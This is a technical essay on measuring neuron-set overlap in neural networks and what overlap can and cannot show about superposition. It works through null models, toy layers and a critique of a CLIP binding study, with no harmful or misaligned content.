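The calculation of chance overlap uses a uniform null, which assumes that every neuron is equally likely to enter a set. This underestimates chance overlap when some neurons respond to nearly every feature. Suppose 6 of the 512 neurons are in every responsive set, perhaps because they react to high contrast. Fur then has 34 other neurons and wheels have 24. If these are random draws from the remaining 506, they share 34 · 24 / 506 = 1.6 on average, which brings the expected total to 7.6. The observed count of 8 is close to this total, although it is four standard deviations above the mean under the uniform null.

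*Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how large this effect can be in models that take sound as well as text. Lin and colleagues selected the 100 or 200 inner MLP units most specific to a label such as "dog" or "angry", once from recordings and once from written descriptions. For animal sounds in the model Qwen2.5-Omni, the two sets for the same label had an average Jaccard index of 0.245, about 1,300 times the random baseline. But sets for different labels, such as the sound of a dog and a sentence about a cat, had an index of 0.093, about 500 times the baseline. The index for matching labels was therefore only 2.6 times the index for different labels. Lin and colleagues had already subtracted each neuron's average activation on the other labels, so that step alone doesn't remove the overlap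 between different labels.

The test for matching labels keeps all the sets fixed and shuffles which recording label is paired with which text label. It then checks whether the true pairing gives a larger gap between matched and mismatched pairs than the shuffled pairings do. This avoids the uniform null, and neurons that appear in many sets raise the overlap of matched and mismatched pairs equally. A vision researcher could use the same test on sets for labels such as fur and wheels, taken once from photographs and once from drawings. The test doesn't apply directly to comparing fur with wheels, because that comparison has no correct pairing.

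A suitable null for that comparison keeps fixed the size of each responsive set and the number of features each neuron responds to. The procedure starts from a table with a row for each neuron, a column for each feature, and a 1 wherever the neuron is in the feature's responsive set.

1. Pick two neurons and two features at random, for example fur and wheels.
2. If one neuron responds to fur but not wheels, and the other to wheels but not fur, exchange their entries. In all other cases leave the table alone.
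3. Repeat this many thousands of times, until little is left of the original arrangement. Every row and column still has its original total.
4. Count the shared neurons for each pair of features, and produce about 1,000 such tables to get an average and a spread.

A neuron that responds to every feature stays in every set, so it adds as much to the expected overlap as to the observed one. With many features, multiplying the uniform chance overlap by 1 + c² gives a rough estimate of the expected overlap, where c is the standard deviation of the number of features per neuron divided by its mean. If half the neurons respond to nothing on the list and the other half all respond to the same number of features, c is 1, so the chance overlap for fur and wheels doubles to 4.69 and the ratio falls to 1.71.

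This null can't show whether a network's features share many neurons overall. The total overlap across all pairs of features depends only on how many features each neuron responds to, so it is the same in every shuffled table. The null can only show that some pairs share more neurons, and others fewer, than expected given how many features each neuron responds to. With only two features it shows nothing, because a neuron that responds to both will still respond to both after any shuffle. The list needs perhaps several dozen features for shuffling to vary the overlaps enough.

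The same arithmetic helps interpret a result in *Representational drift in a code model* (Wilam, 2026), which follows 169 elements of Python through the training of OpenCoder-1.5B, a model that writes code. Each element's set contains the 5% of inner MLP neurons that respond to it most. The median pair of sets shares 13% of its neurons, whereas sets drawn uniformly at random would share 5%. Neurons are also spread very unevenly across the sets. Early in training, 23% of them are in no set, compared with 0.02% if the sets were independent, and by the end three neurons are in all 169. Dropping the unused 23% would raise chance overlap only to 6.5%, so neurons that belong to many sets must account for much of the remaining excess. Because the average overlap depends only on how many sets each neuron is in, an average above 5% isn't evidence that any two particular elements are related.

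### Two calibrations from language models

Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, divide the Jaccard index by its random expectation. For fur and wheels, that expectation is about 0.035, which gives a score of 3.7. This score is slightly higher than the ratio of 3.41 because each shared neuron also makes the union smaller. Harada and Hamada gave language models, mainly Llama 3 8B, 60 statements from a personality questionnaire, 12 for each of five traits such as extraversion. For each trait, they selected the 10% of MLP units whose values before the activation function best ranked that trait's statements above all the others. Two random sets of that size have a Jaccard index of about 0.053, and the index for every pair of traits was far lower.

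Harada and Hamada conclude that largely separate units carry the traits, but they point out that their method selects units that distinguish one trait from the rest. They rank units by average precision, which equals 1 when all 12 statements of a trait come first. A unit that achieves this for extraversion has filled the top 12 places, so its average precision for any other trait can't exceed 0.33. Selecting units this way pushes the overlap below uniform chance whatever the model has learned. Shuffling the trait labels among the statements and repeating the selection would give a fairer expectation, because the shuffled labels exclude each other just as the real ones do.

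The differences between pairs are more informative than how far they all are from 1. Extraversion had a comparatively high overlap with several other traits. When Harada and Hamada raised the activations of the units for agreeableness or negative emotionality, the model's answer often switched to extraversion instead of the intended trait. The overlap seems to reflect something that affects the output, although with five traits the agreement could be a coincidence.

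Dividing the overlap by its random expectation works the same way in vision and has the same problem. When each crop has only one label, a top crop labelled "fur" cannot also count towards "wheels", so a ratio below 1 may only reflect the labelling. Shuffling the crop labels gives a better expectation under the top-n rule. It works poorly under the share rule, because hardly any neuron would pass a sensible threshold with shuffled labels, and it is better to let each crop have several labels.

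The overlap expected between random sets is the bottom of the scale, and Wilam (2026) also measures the top in *Calibrated concept profiles*. Wilam generated two collections of code snippets for each Python element, with the same basic structures but different names and surroundings. The responsive sets from the two collections should be identical, so any difference is noise. For the "for" loop, they overlapped by 0.872. The set for the comprehension, a shorter construction that also uses the word "for", overlaps with the loop's set by 0.250 to 0.266. This is about a quarter of the way from 0.05, the overlap for random sets, to 0.872, the overlap for the same feature measured twice.

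With images, repeating the procedure on each half of the dataset measures a feature's overlap with itself, which serves as the ceiling. If the two sets for fur have 40 neurons each and share 28, the ceiling is 0.70, and the geometric-mean score of 0.231 for fur and wheels is about a third of it. If wheels have a lower ceiling than fur, the lower one is the limit, and Wilam uses it when comparing two forms of one keyword. Without a ceiling, low overlap caused by noise is easy to mistake for a sign that the network represents the features with separate neurons, because noise hides some of the neurons they share.

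The ceiling accounts only for the ways in which the two collections differ. Wilam's collections had the same basic structures, and he found their disagreement too small to serve as a margin of error. A random split of photographs has the same weakness, since both halves contain the same dog breeds. Putting some breeds in one half and the rest in the other would test whether the fur set applies to fur in general.

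Wilam also measures each neuron's response in units of its own spread on ordinary code, so that neurons with a naturally wide range don't fill every set. The same method works for images, with the whole dataset as the ordinary input. However, a ReLU neuron that is almost always zero has a tiny spread, so the spread needs a minimum value to keep the neuron's scores from becoming extremely large. The choice of units affects the sets. When Wilam used coarser definitions of ordinary behaviour, the new sets overlapped with the old ones by a median of 0.73 to 0.87, usually below the noise ceiling. Overlap scores from studies that scale activations differently are therefore not directly comparable.

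The easiest of these checks to adopt may be a comparison with an untrained network. In a copy of OpenCoder with random weights, the two sets for the same element still overlapped by about 0.28, more than five times the overlap expected from uniform chance. Certain inputs excite certain neurons in any network of that design. Running the image procedure on an untrained copy of the vision model would show how much of the overlap between fur and wheels comes from the pictures and the architecture.

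### What a report of an overlap score must state

The essential numbers are the sizes of both sets, the shared count and N. A reader can calculate every score in the two tables from these four, including any that the researcher left out. The report also has to state whether N counts neurons from one layer or several, whether they are inner units or outputs, and whether dead neurons are included. The membership rule and its threshold belong next to the set sizes, which they largely determine.

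To interpret a comparison with chance, readers need to know which null the researcher used. Unless it is the uniform null, they also need the number of features on the list and how many of them each neuron responds to. In every case, they need to know how well each neuron's feature set reproduces on new images, how many pairs the researcher examined, and whether the researcher chose the pair before or after counting.

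All this fits into a few lines, as in this entry, which uses invented values where the example has none so far: "Dog fur has 40 neurons and car wheels have 30, with 8 shared, out of 512 in the last convolutional layer, none dead. We used the mean rule and the 95th percentile. The overlap expected under uniform chance is 2.3; with each neuron's number of features fixed, it is 5.1 ± 1.6 over 1,000 shuffles of 50 features. Self-overlap across image halves is 0.70 for fur and 0.60 for wheels. We tested one pair, chosen in advance." The full entry shows that 8 shared neurons is less than two standard deviations above what this layer's more general neurons would produce for any two features with sets of these sizes. Someone who saw only the ratio of 3.41 would think that fur and wheels are closely linked.

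## What shared neurons can and cannot show about superposition

An overlap score describes which neurons respond to two features. Superposition concerns how many features a layer stores and in which directions, so we need an argument for using overlap to measure it. A good way to test that argument is to calculate both by hand in layers small enough that we know every feature's direction.

### A definition with two conditions

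Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, give a definition that doesn't mention neurons at all. A layer has m dimensions and represents d features, with d larger than m. Feature i has a direction and a strength f(i). A set of these features is in superposition if it meets two conditions:

1. Interference: the direction of every feature in the set is non-orthogonal to that of at least one other feature in the set.
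2. Recoverability: a single decoder can recover the strength of every feature in the set from the activations, within a chosen tolerance ε.

A decoder is any calculation that turns activations back into feature strengths. Its quality for feature i is

R²(i) = 1 − (mean squared error for f(i)) / (variance of f(i))

An R² of 1 means perfect recovery, and an R² of 0 means recovery no better than always guessing the average. The second condition requires an R² of at least 1 − ε for every feature in the set. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses the same definition.

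Responsive sets provide evidence only about the interference condition. A feature's direction consists of the neurons' responses to it, and the responsive set lists the neurons whose responses are large. The set can't show whether the feature is recoverable, because counting neurons doesn't involve decoding anything.

### Three small layers

For all three layers, suppose a researcher presents each feature alone at strength 1 and puts a neuron in that feature's responsive set if the neuron's activation is at least 0.5. This corresponds to collecting top-activating crops. If activations can be negative, the researcher could also collect the crops with the lowest activations and add neurons that reach −0.5 or below.

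The simplest example is a layer with two neurons, A and B, and two features, fur and wheels. If fur had the direction (1, 0) and wheels (0, 1), each feature would have its own neuron. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) for fur and (−0.71, 0.71) for wheels. Their inner product is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, so they are still orthogonal, and rotating them back recovers both strengths exactly. This isn't superposition, because there are only two features in two dimensions and they don't interfere. Both neurons still respond to both features, so if low activations count, the Jaccard index of the two features' neuron sets is 1. With top-activating crops alone, neuron A drops out of the set for wheels, because wheels lower its activation, and the index is 1/2.

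An antipodal pair of features produces the opposite error. Here the layer has one neuron, and fur raises its activation to 1 while wheels lower it to −1. The two features share the layer's only dimension, but the top-activating crops show fur and never wheels, so the measured overlap is 0.

Shi and colleagues calculate how well a decoder can separate such a pair. Applying a ReLU to the activation gives the first feature, and applying a ReLU to the negated activation gives the second. This fails only when both features are present, because they cancel and the decoder outputs zero for both. If the features occur independently, each with probability p, then R² = 1 − p/(1 − p). This is 0.95 for p = 0.05 and 0.99 for p = 0.01, so rare features meet the recoverability condition. The best linear decoder reaches an R² of only 0.5, however rare the features are.

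The third layer has two neurons again, but five features, with directions 72 degrees apart like the corners of a pentagon:

- fur (1, 0)
- wheels (0.31, 0.95)
- grass (−0.81, 0.59)
- sky (−0.81, −0.59)
- brick (0.31, −0.95)

All ten pairs of directions interfere, with an inner product of 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for the rest. A decoder that takes the inner product of the activations with each direction, subtracts 0.31 and applies ReLU still identifies any feature that appears alone. When fur and grass appear together, their directions add up to (0.19, 0.59), which points in the direction for wheels, so the decoder reports wheels but not fur or grass.

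| Layer | Features per dimension | Jaccard index, high activations only | Jaccard index, high and low activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated pair | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Pentagon | 2.5 | 1 for wheels and grass; the other nine pairs share no neurons | 1 for two pairs, 1/2 for six, 0 for two |

With top-activating crops, the rotated pair scores higher than the antipodal pair, although only the antipodal pair is in superposition. Collecting low activations as well makes the two scores equal, so they still can't be used to tell the pairs apart.

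In the pentagon, the score doesn't follow the angles between features either. When low activations count, grass and sky have a Jaccard index of 1 and fur and wheels have an index of 0, but both pairs are 72 degrees apart. Rotating the pentagon by 45 degrees leaves every angle between features unchanged but reduces the number of pairs that share a neuron from eight to six.

### When activations can't be negative

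Both the rotated pair and the antipodal pair rely on negative activations, which don't occur after a ReLU. If ReLU neurons output zero when no feature is present, a shared neuron is better evidence. A neuron that responds to both fur and wheels, with an activation of at least 0.5 for each, adds at least 0.25 to the inner product of their directions, and no other neuron can subtract from it. The directions therefore can't be orthogonal, and the interference condition holds for that pair.

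This still doesn't show that the layer stores more features than it has dimensions. Suppose fur is (1, 0.5) and wheels are (0.5, 1). Both neurons are in both features' sets, so the Jaccard index is 1, but the next layer can recover fur exactly as (4A − 2B)/3 and wheels as (4B − 2A)/3. Shi and colleagues point out that a set of features can meet both conditions without having more features than dimensions. They therefore add the packing degree, which is the largest number of features that meet both conditions together, divided by m. Only a packing degree above 1 shows that the layer stores more recoverable features than it has dimensions. Under Elhage and colleagues' test, a layer has superposition if the table of inner products between all its feature directions can't be inverted. The table for fur and wheels can be inverted, so this test finds no superposition.

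Two features can also share no neurons and still interfere strongly, because the threshold ignores small responses. In a layer of 66 neurons, for example, fur might activate one neuron at 0.6, wheels a different one at 0.6, and both the remaining 64 at 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, each set contains one neuron and the overlap is 0. But the 64 weak responses give the two directions, which both have length 1, an inner product of 0.64, about twice that of neighbours in the pentagon.

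### How sparsity leads to superposition

In the basic experiment of Elhage and colleagues, a network squeezes d features into m numbers and then tries to reconstruct them:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x lists the strengths of the features, each column of W is the direction of one feature, and b is a learned bias. Each feature is absent with probability S and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. Training reduces the squared reconstruction error, weighted by each feature's importance.

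Storing a feature lowers the error, but if its direction isn't orthogonal to the others, interference raises the error again. Without the ReLU, interference always adds at least as much error as storing an extra feature removes, so the network stores at most m features. The ReLU and a negative bias can remove interference when only one feature is present, as in the earlier example with cats, dogs and cars. Most of the remaining error from interference comes from inputs with several features present at once.

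Sparse features rarely occur together. If five independent features are each present half the time, 81% of inputs contain two or more of them, compared with about 2% if each is present 5% of the time. In the experiment with five features and two dimensions, the network stored four features as two antipodal pairs when each of the five was absent 80% of the time, and all five as a pentagon when each was absent 90% of the time.

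If the two features in the antipodal pair are always either fully present or absent, a network that stores one perfectly and always reports the other as absent has an average squared error of p. A network that stores both has an average squared error of 2p², because both readings are wrong whenever the features appear together. Sharing the dimension therefore gives a lower error whenever p is below one half. At p = 0.05, it reduces the error from 0.05 to 0.005.

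Elhage and colleagues estimate the number of features per dimension as

‖W‖² / m

where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squares of all the entries in W. A feature that the network stores has a direction of length close to 1 and adds about 1 to this sum, while one that it drops adds about 0. The sum is therefore roughly the number of stored features. When they trained networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the result stayed at 2 over a wide range of sparsity, because the features formed antipodal pairs.

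They also calculate the fraction of a dimension that each feature gets. This fraction is the squared length of the feature's direction, divided by the sum of the squared projections of all feature directions, including its own, onto that direction. A feature with a dimension to itself gets 1, a feature in an antipodal pair gets 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2, and a feature in the pentagon gets 2/5.

Rotating all the directions together can change every overlap score but leaves both numbers unchanged. Computing either number requires the complete matrix W, with a column for every feature. W is available in a toy model, where it is part of the network and the researchers chose the features themselves, but nobody has the full list of features or their directions for a trained vision model.

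### A crowded layer can score below chance

In a variant closer to a real layer of neurons, Elhage and colleagues also applied a ReLU to h and trained networks with ten features and five neurons. When features were common, the network represented the five most important ones with one neuron each and dropped the rest. As features became rarer, more neurons represented several features each. When each feature was present at most 4% of the time, every feature corresponded to a pair of neurons.

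Five neurons form ten different pairs. If ten features each use a different pair, each neuron serves four features, and 30 of the 45 pairs of features share a neuron, for an average of 0.67 shared neurons. Two random sets of two neurons would share 2 · 2/5 = 0.8 on average. Overlap in this layer is therefore below uniform chance, even though the layer stores twice as many features as it has neurons. This happens because random sets are sometimes identical, while features that the network has to tell apart need different sets. So a ratio of observed to chance overlap below 1 is not evidence against superposition.

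This toy network has its own limitations. Elhage and colleagues trained 1,000 networks for each setting and showed the one with the lowest error. They also note that the ReLU on the neurons doesn't help the network, and that training tends to bypass it. When the neurons had a bias, training made it positive, which kept activations above zero so that the ReLU had no effect.

### Why a short list of features isn't enough

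Layer 4e of InceptionV1 has 832 neurons, so up to 832 features could all have orthogonal directions. A list of 50 features can't show that the layer stores more than 832, even if every pair on the list shares neurons. To show that directly, a researcher would need at least 833 features that a single decoder can recover.

The interference that crowding makes unavoidable can also be too small to notice. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound for the largest inner product, ignoring its sign, among d directions of length 1 in m dimensions:

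√((d − m) / (m(d − 1)))

For five features in two dimensions, the bound is 0.61, so at least one pair must interfere strongly. For 8,320 features in 832 dimensions, it is only 0.033, even though there are ten times as many features as dimensions. Real layers may have much larger overlaps, but the number of features alone doesn't require them.

A short list of features can also miss superposition if it includes the wrong ones. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with ten dimensions on two groups of ten features, where the features in each group always appeared together. The network stored all 20, but the directions within each group were almost orthogonal. Someone who tested only one group would find ten features in ten dimensions and no sign of superposition.

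*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), a study of language models, describes an imaginary layer of 100 neurons in which each neuron represents one feature of Python code and one of romance novels. These 200 features form 19,900 pairs, of which only 100 share a neuron. A researcher who picks 20 of the features at random compares 190 pairs and should expect about one shared neuron.

The study counts this layer as a form of superposition, but Prieto and colleagues use a stricter definition. If both features raise the same neuron in the same way, they have the same direction, and that neuron alone can't show which is present. For two equally rare, independent features, even the best decoder reaches an R² of only 0.5. Doing better would require other information, such as whether the text is code or fiction. Similarly, the crops for the cat-and-car neuron in layer 4e don't show whether the other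 neurons in the layer separate cats from cars.

Whether two features share neurons also depends on whether they occur together. In the toy models, features that never appeared together tended to take opposite directions, an arrangement that top-activating crops can't reveal. Features that always appeared together took orthogonal directions when there was room and otherwise lay side by side.

Prieto and colleagues found more clustering when they compressed data on which of 10,000 words appeared in each Wikipedia passage into 200 dimensions. Related words had similar directions, and the interference between them was partly useful, because a passage containing "December" is more likely to contain "Christmas". The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions, but returned when training also penalised large weights. If fur and whiskers share many neurons, the network may be using the fact that they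 usually appear in the same photographs. Fur and wheels rarely appear together, so sharing between them would need another explanation.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Researchers observe polysemantic neurons, and superposition is one explanation for them. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must respond to several features, as *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes. But polysemantic neurons don't by themselves imply superposition, because a neuron can come to respond to unrelated things in several other ways. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns against making this inference.

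The layer may have enough dimensions for all its features but store them along rotated directions. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* gives this explanation, and the rotated pair is the smallest example of it.

Several features may also end up on one neuron by accident. In 2024 work described by Shi and colleagues, Lecomte and colleagues studied networks with at least as many neurons as features. The random starting weights sometimes favoured the same neuron for several features, and noise or a penalty on activity during training kept them there, even though other neurons were free.

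A calculation can also require neurons that mix features. To multiply two quantities x and y, a network can use the identity xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4, which needs some neurons that respond to x + y and others that respond to x − y. These neurons look polysemantic if x and y are taken as the features, but this isn't superposition, because there are only two quantities in two dimensions.

Finally, a pattern in the crops may not correspond to any feature. Shi and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, which found that the top-activating examples of random directions showed coherent patterns about as often as those of trained neurons. The same could happen with image crops, so a second theme among them isn't firm evidence of a second feature. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes to polysemantic neurons in a trained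 network.

### The special role of the neuron axes

The main reply concerns rotated directions. Elhage and colleagues agree that rotation makes no difference in some parts of a network. If a layer's activations pass straight into a weight matrix, rotating the activations and reversing the rotation in the weights leaves the network's output unchanged. But an activation function such as ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so rotating its inputs changes the result. This encourages features to align with neurons, and Elhage and colleagues therefore call the neuron axes a privileged basis.

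Applying a ReLU to the rotated pair can give different images the same activations. An image with wheels at strength 1 gives (−0.71, 0.71), which the ReLU changes to (0, 0.71). An image with fur at 0.4 and wheels at 0.6 gives (−0.14, 0.71), which also becomes (0, 0.71). The next layer can't distinguish these images, but it could if each feature had its own neuron. To preserve the difference, the network has to align the features with the neurons or add a bias that keeps the activations positive.

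Some experimental evidence supports this reply. In *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025), Bird trained small autoencoders, networks that reproduce their input after compressing it, on handwritten digits and small photographs. Their activation functions acted along axes Bird chose, which mostly differed from the neuron axes. After training, the activations clustered around the chosen axes or directly opposite them, rather than around the neuron axes. In a follow-up, *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025), Bird compared a function applied to each neuron separately with one that depends only on the length of the whole activation vector and so favours no axis. Activations tended to cluster with the first function and stayed more evenly spread with the second.

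These results make an arbitrary rotation a less plausible explanation for shared neurons in a layer with an ordinary activation function. But they come from small autoencoders, and features that tend to cluster around an axis don't necessarily each have their own neuron. The results also don't help rule out accidental sharing, in which several features align with the same neuron.

In a vision transformer, it is better to measure overlap between the inner MLP units than between the MLP's outputs, because a rotation of the outputs could change every overlap score without changing what the network computes. In a convolutional layer, the best place to measure is after the ReLU.

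An overlap score directly measures how many neurons respond to both features under the chosen membership rule. This is useful whether or not the layer is in superposition. For example, someone who switches off the 40 neurons for fur will also remove 8 of the 30 neurons for wheels. But an overlap score is not enough to show superposition. That requires estimated directions for more features than the layer has dimensions, which sparse autoencoders try to provide, and a decoder that can recover all of those features.

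## A controlled test with coloured shapes in CLIP

Features usually occur together in photographs, so it is hard to tell which of them a neuron responds to. Aravindan and colleagues avoided this problem by showing CLIP's image encoder simple coloured shapes that they had drawn themselves, with known features. They wanted to explain why CLIP often fails to connect an attribute with the right object, which researchers call the binding problem.

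They first illustrated this failure with Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the parts of an image that contribute most to its match with a text prompt. Given an image of a red square and a green circle, Grad-CAM correctly highlighted the circle for the prompt "a green circle". For "a green square", it highlighted both shapes, although neither is a green square.

They hypothesise that superposition causes these errors. If one neuron responds to both "red" and "square", the model may fail to represent which object has which property. To test this, they measured which features each neuron responds to most strongly, scored every pair of features for superposition, and checked whether high-scoring pairs are harder to separate in CLIP's output.

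### From 500 images to a list of preferred features

The dataset has 500 images with 1 to 5 objects each. Every object has one of five shapes (circle, triangle, square, pentagon or hexagon), one of six colours (red, green, blue, pink, black or yellow) and one of five positions (the four corners or the centre), which makes 16 features. Aravindan and colleagues first tried CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, but found the neurons' responses to it too hard to analyse.

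The model is CLIP-ViT-L/14, a vision transformer with 24 layers. The neurons are the 1,024 outputs of each layer's MLP, 24,576 in total. For each neuron, Aravindan and colleagues ranked the 500 whole images, not crops, by activation and kept the top 30. The encoder divides an image into 256 patches, so each neuron has at least 256 values per image, and the researchers don't state how they reduced these to one. Taking the maximum could give a different top 30 from taking the average.

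A neuron's affinity for feature i is that feature's share of everything in its top images:

a(i) = o(i) / (o(1) + o(2) + … + o(16))

Here o(i) is the average number of times feature i occurs per top image. The 16 affinities of a neuron always sum to 1. Their Shannon entropy measures how evenly they are spread:

H = −(a(1) ln a(1) + a(2) ln a(2) + … + a(16) ln a(16))

Entropy, measured in nats, is highest (ln 16 = 2.77) when all the affinities are equal and falls as they become concentrated on a few features. Aravindan and colleagues treat the neurons with the lowest entropy as the most selective and call them feature neurons.

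The main example is neuron 563 of layer 16, whose top images show mostly circles, squares and the colour pink. Neuron 447 of layer 22 prefers circles, pentagons and the centre position, and neuron 466 of layer 18 prefers pink and black shapes. Neuron 563's patch activations were high around circles, squares, and pink or red objects, and low around triangles and blue objects. They were also high in images with a single preferred object, and low throughout an image that contained only a triangle.

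These maps are the best evidence in the study, because they show that the preference doesn't depend on several objects appearing together. But circles and squares may not be unrelated features for this neuron. Among shapes of equal width, a square covers the most area, a circle 79% as much and a triangle at most half as much. A neuron that responds to the amount of pink or red would prefer squares and circles to triangles. Drawing each shape at several sizes would test this. Neuron 466 is harder to explain with a single feature, since pink and black have little in common, but the paper shows only top images for it, not activation maps.

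### Why low entropy favours combinations

The entropy ranking also determines which neurons enter the later analysis, and it puts neurons tuned to combinations of features first. The calculation below, which is not in the paper, shows why.

Suppose all of a neuron's top images show one object. Each image then adds one shape, one colour and one position to the count, so each of these three groups makes up a third of the total. The entropy becomes

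H = ln 3 + (H(shape) + H(colour) + H(position)) / 3

where H(shape) is the entropy of the shapes alone, and likewise for the other two. For a pure circle neuron, H(shape) is 0. If its circles come in all colours and positions equally often, H(colour) is ln 6 = 1.79 and H(position) is ln 5 = 1.61. The neuron's entropy is therefore 1.10 + 3.40/3 = 2.23. The table gives the result for several imaginary neurons, with everything not mentioned evenly mixed.

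| The neuron's top images show | Entropy in nats |
|---|---|
| red circles in the top left corner | 1.10 |
| red circles | 1.64 |
| pink circles and pink squares | 1.87 |
| red objects | 2.17 |
| circles | 2.23 |
| circles and squares | 2.46 |
| anything | 2.77 |

A neuron that responds only to circles is as selective as a neuron can be, but it ranks behind a neuron for red circles. The circle-or-square neuron, the simplest example of one neuron responding to two features, ranks lower still. A neuron with the preferences reported for neuron 563 has an entropy of 1.87. Without its colour preference, its entropy would be 2.46, so it ranks high mainly because of that preference.

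The calculation is also biased towards neurons whose top images contain few objects. If a circle neuron's top images each contain one circle and two random objects, its entropy is 2.71, almost the same as for a neuron with no preference, because the calculation counts all three objects. Aravindan and colleagues report that the top images of low-entropy neurons mostly show a single object, and take this as evidence of specialisation. But the ranking would favour neurons with single-object images even if many others were just as specialised.

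Few images in the dataset show only a circle. If each number of objects from 1 to 5 is equally common, about 100 of the 500 images show a single object, and about 20 of those show a circle. Even for a perfect circle neuron, the last ten or so of the 30 top-activating images would have to show more than one object.

For the later analysis, Aravindan and colleagues kept the 1,000 neurons with the lowest entropy, about 4% of all neurons. Like the top-n rule, this cutoff fills the list even if few neurons are selective. If every neuron's ranking of one-object images were random, chance unevenness in samples of 30 would still give the lowest 4% an entropy below about 2.64.

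Computing the three entropies separately would remove the preference for combinations. A neuron would count as selective if any of H(shape), H(colour) or H(position) was well below the value expected for 30 random images. The pure circle neuron and the red-circle neuron would both have the lowest possible shape entropy. The circle-or-square neuron would come next, with H(shape) = ln 2 = 0.69 instead of ln 5 = 1.61.

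Even then, top images couldn't show how a neuron combines its features. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 1 for a red square, 1 for a blue circle and 2 for a red circle, while another has activations of 0, 0 and 2 for the same shapes. The first adds up two features, and the second detects only their combination. The dataset has about 50 red circles, enough to fill the top 30 for both neurons, so their affinities could be identical. The difference matters for the hypothesis because the first neuron's activation could be the same for a red shape as for a round one, while the second's shows which colour goes with which shape.

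### What the pair score measures

To measure superposition between two features f and g, Aravindan and colleagues add up a fraction over the 1,000 selected neurons:

S(f, g) = Σ (a(f) + a(g)) / (a(1) + a(2) + … + a(16))

The denominator is 1 for every neuron, because affinities sum to 1 by definition. If A(f) is the sum of all 1,000 neurons' affinities for f, the score is simply

S(f, g) = A(f) + A(g)

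S therefore measures how common the two features are in the top images, whether or not the same neurons respond to both. A small example with two neurons and two features, circle and square, illustrates this by comparing S with another score, which adds up the smaller of each neuron's two affinities.

| Affinities for circle and square | S | Sum of the smaller affinities |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 2 | 0 |
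| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 2 | 1 |

In the first row each feature has its own neuron, and in the second both neurons respond to both features. S is the same in both rows, while the other score differs. If the count also includes each image's colour and position, all these numbers fall to a third of their value, but the comparison stays the same.

The scores for all 120 pairs of the 16 features depend on only 16 numbers. For any network, S(red, circle) + S(blue, square) equals S(red, square) + S(blue, circle). S can therefore show that red or circles are common overall, but not that red shares unusually many neurons with circles. This argument and the ones about S that follow are based on the formula and do not come from the paper.

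Aravindan and colleagues compare S with two measures of how well CLIP's output separates the features. Both use a feature's centroid, the average of the image embeddings for that feature. The first measure is the distance between two centroids, and the second is the fraction of embeddings whose nearest centroid belongs to the wrong feature. Feature pairs with a higher S tended to have closer centroids and more misclassified embeddings.

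In their results, Aravindan and colleagues call this "a weak correlation that warrants further investigation" and report it as scatter plots without a coefficient. In their conclusion, they go much further and describe superposition as a key bottleneck for binding. On their conference poster, they also leave out the word "weak" and state that entangled neurons contribute to more binding errors. S doesn't measure sharing, so the plots couldn't support that claim even if the correlation were strong.

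The make-up of the dataset could produce a weak correlation by itself. Suppose the number of objects varies evenly from 1 to 5 and no two objects share a position. Any two positions then appear together in about 40% of the images, but any two colours in only about 15%. If each centroid averages all images with its feature, the centroids for two positions share many images and tend to be close together. Positions also get a higher S because there are five positions and six colours. With 1,000 neurons that rank images at random, S would be about 133 for two positions and 111 for two colours. Pairs with a high S would then have closer centroids even though no neuron responds to any particular feature.

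This bias may explain only part of the pattern, since real neurons' affinities vary by much more than the difference between 133 and 111. Comparing positions only with positions and colours only with colours would easily remove the bias. The sum of the smaller affinities needs the same precaution. A neuron for red circles adds 1/3 to the red-and-circle pair, but a circle-or-square neuron can add only 1/6 to the circle-and-square pair, because an object has just one shape. The sum also has to be compared with chance overlap, because neurons with no preference add a little to every pair.

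### Are MLP outputs the right neurons?

The paper describes each MLP as two layers of 1,024 neurons. A copy of the model's configuration file on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, lists 1,024 outputs but 4,096 inner units per MLP. The 24 layers therefore have 98,304 inner units, four times the number of outputs in the study.

Two other studies count the MLP's inner units as neurons instead. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (2024) counts CLIP's neurons by the width of the MLP, and *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) defines a neuron as one value directly after the activation function, in both language and vision transformers. The network adds the MLP's outputs to the residual stream, the running total that each layer receives and passes on. Elhage and colleagues give the residual stream as an example of a representation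 without a privileged basis.

In language models, the choice between inner units and outputs makes a large difference. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the smallest set of units that lets Llama 3.1 8B choose between singular and plural verbs. They kept the units that contributed most and fixed all others at their average activation. The sets could be about 100 times smaller with inner units than with outputs. Arora and colleagues suspect this is because only the inner units form a privileged basis. The experiment measures how units affect the model's answers, not how they respond to inputs, so it doesn't show how many features CLIP's outputs respond to. But it suggests that a feature confined to a few inner units can be spread over a great many outputs.

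But the outputs may not be completely arbitrary. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested single units in the hidden states of 12 language models. They matched each unit in one model with the most similar unit in another and measured the correlation on new sentences. They then repeated this after randomly rotating one model's activations, which preserves all distances but replaces every unit with a mixture of the original ones. The average correlation was 0.27 for the original units and 0.25 after the rotation. The difference is small, but the original units had the higher correlation in all 12 comparisons. They also cite Khosla and colleagues (2026), who found a similar advantage for the original units in vision networks.

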